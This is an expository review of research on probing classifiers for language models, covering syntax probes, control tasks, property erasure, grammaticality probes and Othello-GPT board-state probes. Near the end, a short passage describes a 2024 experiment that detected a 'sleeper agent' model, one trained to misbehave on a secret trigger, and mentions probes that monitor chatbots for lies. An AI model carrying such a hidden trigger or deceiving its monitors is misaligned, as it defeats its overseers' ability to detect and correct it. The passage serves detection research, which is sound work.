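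The drop probably overstates how much the probes relied on meaning. BERT did not learn these invented words in training, so its vectors may contain less information about the sentence. Replacing a verb also removes information that many linguists would count as grammar, such as whether the verb takes an object. BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points, on sentences where meaning is little help, is better evidence of syntactic information than its score on ordinary text. A comparison with an untrained BERT would make this evidence stronger.

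### Shortcuts in edge-probing data

A probe can also get answers right because the same words appeared in its training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for ten edge-probing tasks and counted the test items that a probe could label by recalling an identical item from training. These made up 97% of test items for part of speech in the Penn Treebank, 62% for dependency labels, 45% for constituents and 3% for relations between entities.

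They describe these as items that had only one label in training. This cannot be right for part of speech, because a table of each word's most common tag would then score at least 97%, but it scores about 90%. The figure is probably the share of test words that appear in the training data.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the test sets and compared trained networks with networks of the same design with random weights. The table shows results for BERT-base with an MLP probe. The scores on all items are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

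| Task (accuracy, %) | Trained, all items | Random, all items | Trained, filtered | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Dependency labels | 93.2 | 65.2 | 86.9 | 44.1 |
| Constituents | 79.1 | 60.4 | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Semantic roles | 84.6 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Whether two words are linked | 90.1 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 80.1 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, filtering hurt the random network more than the trained one, usually more than twice as much. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that shortcuts in the data largely explain why random networks can score nearly as well as trained ones, and that ordinary accuracy separates the two once the shortcuts are removed.

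The table supports this best for part of speech, where filtering widened the gap from 14 points to 36. Filtering widened the gap by only three or four points for constituents and semantic roles, and slightly narrowed it for links between words. Better word vectors may also explain some of the part-of-speech result, because they help a probe label words absent from its training data, which probably make up the filtered test set.

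Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether probing needs description length. They argue that with a simple probe and a large dataset, the code length should not depend on which network produced the vectors. But their formula counts only the bits needed to send the probe. The number of bits needed to send the labels still depends on the vectors, and Voita and Titov had measured large differences in total code length. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's experiments better support a narrower point, that a harder test set can reveal a difference that accuracy on an easy one hides.

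### The order of tasks in BERT's layers

The choice of test items also affects the pipeline order that Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT, which ran from part of speech through syntax to semantic roles and coreference. Their main measure, the expected layer, averages the layers at which a probe's score improves. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the findings but disputed their interpretation. They sorted the test items by context length, the distance between an item's first and last words. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer items.

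A difference in length can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. Suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 2 for short items and 5 for long ones, while named entities have 3 and 6. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if 80% of the dependencies are long and 80% of the entities are short, the averages are 4.4 for dependencies and 3.6 for entities, so entities seem to come first. Slobodkin and colleagues found that dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range of lengths, but a higher one when the dependencies were all long and the entities all short.

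Choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task let them produce 196 different orders of seven tasks, which did not include part of speech. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats one dataset's order as a fact about BERT. But seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so changing the lengths cannot produce every order.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically, starting with a 2019 study in which Jawahar and colleagues probed BERT with ten sentence-level tasks and placed surface information in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. But scores on all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. The rank correlation between the best layers and the supposed order was 0.60 for all ten tasks, but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks. Niu and colleagues'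 own probe, which learns how much weight to give each layer and word position, gave similar correlations of 0.50 and 0.13.

Whether the results of Tenney and colleagues followed the pipeline order depended on the measure. The expected layer followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.93, while the centre of gravity of the mixing weights did not (0.32, which could easily be chance). For every task, the largest single gain came in the first four layers. Niu and colleagues argue that the data are equally consistent with all layers containing surface, syntactic and semantic information, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

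Part of the overlap between syntax and semantics comes from how researchers label the tasks. The "semantic" tasks include the tense of the main verb and the number of the subject, and Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical. Their analysis therefore shows that this set of tasks cannot separate syntax from semantics by layer, which is a weaker result than showing that BERT's layers do not separate them.

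A modest version of the pipeline result still holds. Probes can recover surface properties and parts of speech from low layers, and tasks that depend on distant words tend to gain more from higher ones. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, found much the same pattern by examining the words BERT predicts from each layer, without training a probe. The layers at which it appeared differed between classes of words. These findings do not show that BERT completes one step of analysis and passes the result to the next.

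### Properties that cannot help the task

When a probe found tense in a network trained for some task, researchers often inferred that the network needed tense to do the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help the network choose an answer.

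Ravichander and colleagues called this a control dataset, and made two more in which all subjects or all objects were singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on random samples of the original pairs, equal in size to the control datasets. A control dataset changes the network's training data, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, which changes the labels that the probe learns.

The probes did almost equally well with both datasets. For an LSTM that averages its states into a sentence vector, a probe predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy after training on the control dataset and 82.9% after the random sample. Guessing would score 50%. Across all the networks and properties, the control dataset never lowered the score by more than 2.6 points. The words that carried the property in the probe's test data did not appear in its training data, so the probe had not just memorised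 them.

Much of the information came from the networks' GloVe word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on all the pairs, tense accuracy in the same LSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The remaining accuracy still did not depend on whether tense was useful. With random word vectors, the network scored 63.1% after training on the control dataset and 63.8% after training on the random sample.

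They also built an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings of *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although that letter had nothing to do with the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

As the results from untrained networks had suggested, a network may keep information about a property because nothing in training caused it to discard that information. The experiments show only that a probe's success is not evidence for or against the network's use of tense. They do not show that a network trained on ordinary data ignores tense. The automatic method for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included in the control datasets by mistake, though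 they are unlikely to explain such similar scores.

### Erasing a property

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a property is to remove it and see whether the network's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT's word predictions. They began by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe separates two labels along a direction w, they replace each vector h with

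h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

which has no component along w. The probe can then no longer tell the labels apart. Another linear probe might still succeed by using a different direction, so they train a new probe on the altered vectors, erase its directions and repeat. They stop when a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Finally, they feed the altered vectors into the layer that predicts words.

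Removing any directions from a vector may damage it, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They counted a property as used only if erasing it did more harm than removing random directions. The table shows results for BERT-base, whose final vectors have 768 numbers. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right about 94% of the time without any erasure.

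| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions erased | Word prediction after random erasure (%) | Word prediction after erasing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
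| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but that the network apparently does not use at this point in its processing. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet erasing this information does not reduce the network's accuracy. The result for the 12 part-of-speech tags is good evidence that the network does use them, because erasing the tags lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by about 4. The dependency result is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing of the vector, whichever directions are removed.

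Elazar and colleagues got similar results when they hid the word, as in BERT's training. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3% when they erased the directions that encoded the 12 tags, but only to 54.6% when they erased the same number of random directions. Grammatical words were affected most. Accuracy on determiners such as *the* fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT also began to predict words of the wrong class, such as *rotate* in place of *and*, as one would expect if it had used the erased directions to choose which class of word to predict.

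Elazar and colleagues reported no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (0.09, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because they tested only six properties and erased very different numbers of directions for each. If importance is instead measured as the extra harm compared with random erasure, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.58, but with only six properties this can't be distinguished from chance. The results for phrase boundaries are a better reason than the correlation not to infer use from accuracy.

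Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers. When the word was visible, erasing the 12 tags did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points, although ordinary probes could read the tags from every layer with over 80% accuracy. They took this as evidence against the view that BERT handles part of speech in its early layers. Another explanation is that later layers can restore what an earlier one has lost. Tags erased in the first seven layers were largely readable again in later layers, but after layer 11 only one layer remains to restore them. When the word was hidden, phrase boundaries mattered more in the middle layers, so BERT may use them before the final layer.

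### Whether erasure removes the right thing

Amnesic probing depends on the probe finding the directions that encode the property. Elazar and colleagues had warned that a probe may rely on any feature that correlates with the label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on such features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

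For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the first encoding the property and the second encoding something the network needs for its task. The vectors are (1, 1) and (3, −1) for one value of the property, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) for the other. A probe that uses only the first number classifies every vector correctly, and the nearest vectors are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies every vector correctly, but its nearest vectors are 1.41 away. Common training methods favor a larger distance between the boundary and the nearest vectors, so they produce the second probe. Erasing its direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). A network that used only the second number could distinguish these two vectors before the erasure but not after, even though it never used the property.

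Kumar and colleagues checked this on classifiers they had trained not to use a given property. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as *never*. Erasing that property with INLP should not have affected the classifier. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, repeated erasure reduced the classifier to guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

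Removing random directions does not answer this objection, because a random direction is much less likely than the probe's to coincide with features the network needs. The problem also seems likely to arise in word prediction, since a word's identity and its part of speech are closely related. In a more helpful control, Elazar and colleagues retrained BERT's output layer after the erasure, with the correct label as an extra input. With the word hidden, accuracy recovered fully for the 12 tags, to 66.5%, but only to 20.5% for dependency labels, so the erasure of dependency labels had clearly removed much more than the labels. Even a full recovery does not prove that only the tags were removed, because both the retraining and the extra input can improve predictions.

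*LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to remove everything a linear probe could use while changing the vectors as little as possible. Erasing part of speech this way still made left-to-right language models much worse at predicting text, whereas erasing random directions had little or no effect. This supports the main finding about part of speech, although an older erasure method would have exaggerated the effect.

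INLP did badly in a direct comparison with LEACE and mean projection, a simpler method based on the average vector for each label. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random erasure did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties tested, which did not happen with the other two methods. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that all the leading methods tend to disturb other properties more as they remove more of the target property. Changing a property to a different value was more reliable than removing it.

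### Controls and causal claims

Belinkov's 2022 review of probing brings together much of this criticism. It concludes that absolute claims about a representation's quality are hard to support, but that better controls and measures make relative claims possible, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. To test whether the network uses a property, the review recommends intervening on the network.

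The interventions that Belinkov reviews gave mixed results. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's internal states, and the model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features that a model uses, while Elazar and colleagues found that probes do not always do so. Both conclusions can be true, so researchers have to test each property separately.

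Belinkov advises researchers to match the control to the claim. He recommends control datasets for properties of sentences, which control tasks do not suit, and a measure of the probe's complexity for studies of how easily a property can be extracted. He does not expect each study to apply every control, but he recommends that every study report a lower and an upper bound for its scores. He also notes that few researchers had examined how the choice of probing data affects the results, a problem that Ray Choudhury and Kalra took up a year later. Belinkov's review appeared before the proof by Kumar and colleagues. That proof makes his advice on interventions harder to follow, because an erasure guided by a probe can inherit the probe's mistakes.

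## Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour in large language models, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, researchers found almost no relationship between large language models' scores on syntax probes and how well the models handle grammar. Such a relationship would be expected if the probes measured grammatical knowledge. Two studies from 2026 had more success with probes that predict whether a sentence is grammatical rather than the shape of its syntax tree.

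### Tree scores and grammar scores in 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models with up to 8 billion weights, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence, such as *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, and a slightly different ungrammatical one, in this case with *aggravates* instead of *aggravate*. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, all generated from templates. Agarwal and colleagues group the sets into 13 phenomena.

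They trained three linear probes on Penn Treebank sentences. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and the orthogonal probe both predict distances in the syntax tree, but the orthogonal probe may only rotate the vectors and rescale their dimensions. The head probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it also has to learn the direction of the links. To limit the influence of word identity, they subtracted each word's context-free vector from its representation. They then ran the probes on BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted a line through the 32 models:

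BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

A model with better vectors overall might score higher on both the syntax probes and the tests of grammatical behaviour. To control for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a fourth probe on a task unrelated to sentence structure. It took two words with the same part of speech and predicted the distance between their context-free GloVe vectors.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
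|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score accounts for, and it can fall slightly below zero. The structural probe accounted for about 5% of the variation, hardly more than the control. On the head probe's layers, the control predicted BLiMP accuracy better than any of the syntax probes did, with an adjusted R² of 0.117.

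Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes does not predict grammatical performance at all, but their data make a strong relationship unlikely without ruling out a modest one. With only 32 models, the slope for the structural probe could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.04 and 0.30. At the upper end, a model that scored 10 points higher on the probe would score 3 points higher on BLiMP. The comparison also mixes architectures and uses a substitute for sentence probability for RoBERTa and T5, which probably added noise.

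Among the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement (*Many girls insulted themselves*, not *herself*) had a significant relationship with a syntax probe. The adjusted R² was 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for the orthogonal one. Agarwal and colleagues suspect a coincidence, because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about equally well. This calls for caution, but the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and the syntax probes still predicted it after the regression accounted for the control. The lack of any relationship on subject-verb agreement is a bigger problem for the probes, because a model would seem to need the link between the subject and verb there.

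To test this more directly, they checked whether the structural probe found that link (between *prints* and *aggravate* in the example) and whether the model preferred the right verb in the same pair. They used two difficult sets on agreement and two on questions such as those with a displaced *what*. In three of the four sets, for most models, one succeeded and the other failed in roughly 40% to 60% of pairs. This figure is hard to interpret without the separate success rates. If a probe finds the link in 90% of pairs and the model chooses correctly in 50%, their results must differ in at least 40%, even if the probe succeeds every time the model does.

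A comparison within each model avoids this difficulty. If tree recovery were positively related to grammatical accuracy, the structural probe should recover more of the tree in sentences from the pairs that the model gets right. At least five models showed a significant difference in this direction in only 8 of the 67 BLiMP sets.

### Where the probes go wrong

A probe can miss a syntactic link that the model has represented, which would weaken any relationship between the two scores. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for the conditions in which this might happen. They tested the structural probe and the polar probe, which also identifies the direction and type of each link, on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large.

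On ordinary English text, both probes found fewer links as the two words got further apart and as the head lay deeper in the tree. When the head was ten links deep, the probes did no better than distances between the model's raw vectors, which require no trained probe. The words' surprisal, which is higher for words the model expects less, made little difference.

Distance and depth often increase together in ordinary text, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences that varied each separately. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, cut accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points once the words were three places apart. Accuracy also fell with depth when subject and verb stayed adjacent.

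On quite simple sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, the probes produced more wrong analyses than right ones, often linking the verb to the nearer noun, *cat*. They made this error more often when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. People also make more agreement errors when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, but they would rarely misunderstand who moves in a sentence this short.

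Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to favour such links. The model may store syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts. Or the model's own representation of the sentence may be wrong, which is the only one of these causes that is a fault in the model.

The first two could help explain why Agarwal and colleagues found so little. In the agreement pairs they singled out, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, and structural probes are least reliable on such sentences. A model could choose *aggravate* correctly while the probe links the verb to *vase*.

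The surprisal result is compatible with Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's Jabberwocky experiment, because a model has learned a vector for an unexpected real word but not for an invented one.

### Probes for grammaticality

A tree probe is an indirect test of whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The usual direct test compares the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, but these also depend on a sentence's length and content. *The key to the cabinets are on the table* is ungrammatical but may well be more probable than a long, correct sentence about an unusual event. BLiMP avoids most of this problem by comparing nearly identical sentences, but it does not show whether the model separates grammaticality from probability internally.

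In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (May 2026) trained a probe to make this distinction without using examples from linguists. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe was a linear classifier that predicted from the last token's vector whether a sentence was an original or a damaged copy.

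This probe did better than sentence probability on BLiMP's pairs in all six models tested. In Gemma-2-9B it was right 88% of the time, compared with 75% for probability, while in OLMo-3-7B the gap was about one point. The probe's advantage was clearer on CoLA, a collection of single sentences that people have marked as acceptable or not. Wang and colleagues measured the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one, which was 0.75 to 0.82 for the probe and 0.63 to 0.69 for probability.

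In July, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tried an even simpler probe on 25 models. Their mass-mean probe averages the vectors of grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of ungrammatical ones (μ₀) and takes the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After centring the vectors, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ·x is positive, where x is the vector of the final punctuation mark. The probe has nothing else to fit, so it has little capacity to memorise.

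Li and Kim computed θ from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it beat one with shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five points. The success rate ranged from 13% of the 67 sets for the smallest model (14 million weights) to 94% for one with 14 billion. In their five strongest models, successful English probes averaged only about 67% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

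### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both probes transferred to kinds of error not in their training data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on randomly damaged sentences and tested it on the subtler errors in BLiMP. Li and Kim also trained probes on a single BLiMP set and tested them on others. When they excluded test sets on the same phenomenon as the training set, the average success rate fell by only about two points. This transfer is much stronger evidence of linguistic structure than a tree probe's high score on more sentences from the newspaper it was trained on.

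Both studies also found that probability did better on some phenomena and the probe on others. In Wang and colleagues' results, probability was right on 98% or 99% of anaphor agreement pairs in every model, while the probe scored 90% to 98%. On argument structure, which concerns the phrases a verb can take, the probe scored 79% to 85% and probability 65% to 73%.

Studies seem to disagree about whether probes or sentence probabilities work better overall. Li and Kim compared the two on the same BLiMP pairs and found that probability did much better in small models, but that the probe matched and sometimes beat it in large ones.

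| | Wang and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6, with 1 to 9 billion weights | 25, with 14 million to 14 billion |
| Layer | The best one, usually near the middle | The last one |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Difference of two averages |
| Training sentences | Up to 80,000 | 1,600 |
| Source of errors | Random damage to ordinary text | Linguists' examples |
| Probe's lead over probability on BLiMP pairs | About 1 to 13 points | −13.4 to +6.9 points |

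Model size probably accounts for much of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues tested only models with at least a billion parameters. Their probe also had far more data and a choice of layer, both of which should help it. They also divided each sentence's log-probability by its length, which can change which sentence scores higher when the two sentences of a pair have different numbers of tokens. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it is still unclear whether probes or probabilities measure grammatical knowledge better.

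### Whether the signal is grammaticality

A grammaticality probe might only be detecting how probable a sentence is. Li and Kim tested this by training the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then give reversed answers, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Wang and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.23 to 0.31 between probe scores and sentence probabilities on BLiMP.

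These tests address only the probability of the whole sentence. An ungrammatical sentence of common words can be probable overall and still contain one word to which the model assigned a very low probability. Neither test rules out the possibility that the sentence's final vector reflects that word's low probability.

The results on meaning make surprising words a less attractive explanation for the probes' performance, because implausible sentences also contain them. Wang and colleagues' probe did worse than sentence probability at picking the sensible sentence from pairs in which both were grammatical. Li and Kim's probes, fitted to plausible sentences, lost about one point of accuracy on average when judging the grammar of implausible ones. The probes responded to plausibility, truth or similar properties in some datasets, but succeeded in only 11% of those tests, compared with 56% of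 tests across BLiMP sets.

The evidence across languages is more mixed. Wang and colleagues' English-trained probe beat or matched probability on single sentences in Swedish, Italian, Russian and Japanese, but probability did better on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested. Li and Kim found that in the Llama models, probes fitted to English worked almost as well on other languages as probes fitted to those languages, but they worked much less well in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Some models therefore seem to have a signal for grammaticality that is shared across languages, but not all have it to the same degree.

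Neither study includes an untrained network in its main comparisons, though transfer from one kind of error to another makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

### Proficiency probes on unfamiliar corpora

Transfer to new corpora is a demanding test, and some probes fail it badly. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used five kinds of linear and nonlinear probe to predict language learners' writing proficiency from the embeddings of seven models. Their data were 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine corpora, labelled on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2.

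The score measures agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large errors lower it more than small ones. When the training and test essays came from the same mixture of corpora, the probes averaged 0.587. When the researchers held out a whole corpus for testing, the average fell to 0.379. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 in the first test and 0.336 in the second, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

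Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute the fall in the probes' scores to cues specific to each corpus. The corpora differ in language, essay topics, rating methods and mix of levels, so a probe that can identify an essay's corpus can use that to estimate its level fairly well. The baseline's score also fell, by about half as much, so some of the loss comes from the difficulty of transferring any method between corpora.

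Proficiency is much broader than grammaticality, so the failure does not count against the grammaticality probes. It does show that a held-out test set proves little when it comes from the same sources as the training set. Most syntax probes since 2018 have been tested only this way.

### What 337 papers report

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off of July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Probes most often performed best on the middle layers of the network.

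The 85% is based on authors' own conclusions, and Graichen and colleagues note that it may partly reflect a preference for publishing positive results. They do not report in the main text of the review how many of the 147 studies used control tasks, untrained networks or any other control. The figure therefore cannot show how many of the successes would meet the objections raised since 2019.

In one comparison, Graichen and colleagues found that models' behaviour varies clearly between linguistic phenomena, and is generally better on agreement than on phenomena that also involve meaning, such as quantifiers. But the share of probing studies that report success hardly varies between phenomena. The researchers take this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' view that successful probing alone is not a reliable measure of syntactic ability.

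Researchers seem to have become more cautious. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critical review appeared. The evidence is narrow, since 69% of the papers tested only English and 58% of the individual results came from BERT and its variants.

### Evidence that does not depend on probe accuracy

The broadest support for the claim that language models represent syntax now comes from their behaviour. Across the papers in the review, models averaged 72% on BLiMP, and the best model matched or beat human performance in 7 of 11 categories. Models that did well on one phenomenon also tended to do well on others, which suggests some general grammatical ability. This behaviour shows that a model has information about grammar, but not how the model represents it.

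Interventions such as amnesic probing can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, though only 19% of the reviewed studies used one. Graichen and colleagues describe an example from Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), who found a mechanism for subject-verb agreement that Gemma 2B uses in both English and Spanish. When they shifted the relevant activations for a Spanish sentence towards those for an English one, the model changed the grammatical number of the verb it predicted. This is direct evidence that the model uses the information in those activations, because the experiment measured the model's prediction rather than a probe's.

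Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, combined an intervention with structural probes in 13 models of up to 27 billion weights. They compared three kinds of question:

- *What did she see him eat?*
- *What did she expect him to eat?*
- *What did she think he ate?*

By their analysis, the second verb is one link from its subject in all three sentences. Yet in every model, at most layers, the probe put *he* and *ate* closest together, *him* and *eat* further apart in the first question, and *him* and *eat* furthest apart in the second. Chen and Chin argue that the models represent a distinction from Chomsky's theory of clause structure that is absent from the probe's training labels.

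The result may have a simpler explanation. Chen and Chin acknowledge that *him* can be analysed as depending on *expect* rather than *eat*, and they checked the distances with an automatic parser. If the treebank used to train the probe attaches *him* to the first verb in such sentences, the probe learned to put *he* and *ate* closer together than *him* and *eat*. The extra word *to* could account for the longest distance.

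Chen and Chin's intervention is informative under either explanation. They replaced the model's internal vector for the first verb with the vector for a verb of another type, such as *think* in place of *expect*, without changing the sentence itself. In 8 of the 13 models, swaps in either direction moved both tracked distances as predicted. The first verb therefore affects how these models represent the clause after it. But the effect was again measured as distances from a probe, and Chen and Chin leave open whether the models use this structure to predict words.

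## Probes for truth, deception and world states, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have used probes to support claims beyond grammar, such as that a network tracks the discs on a game board or that its internal vectors reveal when it is lying. All the problems from the syntax debate can come up again, but which ones matter depends on what the probe is for.

Some probes are used as detectors. Someone monitoring a chatbot for lies may not care what the probe responds to, as long as it sorts new conversations correctly and raises few false alarms. Probes suit this job because they need little computation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe in 2025 to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. The probe performed about as well as language models fine-tuned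 for the same job, while using up to a million times less computation.

Other researchers treat a probe's success as evidence that a network represents something. Even an accurate probe can be poor evidence of this, because it may be responding to something else. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave badly when its input contains a secret trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues took prompts that ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous, some answered "yes" and some "no", and subtracted one group's average vector from the other's. The resulting direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative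 one, so guessing gives 0.5.

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the trigger shifting the vectors so far that many directions would separate the two groups. The probe works as an alarm for this model, but its success is weak evidence that the direction represents danger or deception.

### Board positions in Othello networks

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc and turns over any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move from the moves so far. The network received only the squares played, such as A4, and not the rules, a picture of the board or the colours of the discs.

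The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 47% of the time. The table gives the best layer's accuracy, and its last row comes from a later study.

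| Network and labels (accuracy, %) | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, black/white/empty | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Trained on championship games, black/white/empty | 76.4 | 90.6 |
| Trained on random games, black/white/empty | 79.6 | 98.3 |
| Trained on random games, mine/yours/empty | 99.6 | – |

Training on random games raised a linear probe's accuracy by only about six points, but an MLP probe's by almost 24. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the familiar worry that the MLP, rather than the network, may have computed the board state. Results from the untrained network are good evidence against this. Its vectors also preserve traces of the moves, yet switching from the linear probe to the MLP raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. This evidence is not conclusive, because training could make the past moves much easier to read without making the network compute the board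 state.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by relabelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate.

The labels matter because a linear probe can add stored values but cannot multiply them. Suppose the network stores a number m for each disc, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is then black if mt is +1 and white if it is −1. A linear probe therefore fails on colours, while a small MLP can learn the product. Li and colleagues' MLP probably did some computation of its own, but only this multiplication.

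Nanda and colleagues also report that a linear probe on an untrained network was 34% to 37% accurate. This is too low to be a fair baseline, since a probe that always answered "empty" would beat it. Li and colleagues' figure of about 73% is a stricter comparison, although it uses black and white labels.

Another baseline measures how much of the board someone could guess without applying the rules. Garg trained classifiers on which player had placed each disc and how long ago, ignoring every later flip. They reached 80% on black and white labels and 81% on mine and yours. Linear probes score no higher than this on black and white, so those scores are not evidence that the network tracks flips, but they score far higher on mine and yours. Garg's own MLP probe reached 89% on black and white, about halfway from the baseline to a perfect score. Li and colleagues' MLP, which had much more training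 data, reached 98.3%, which would be more than nine-tenths of the way.

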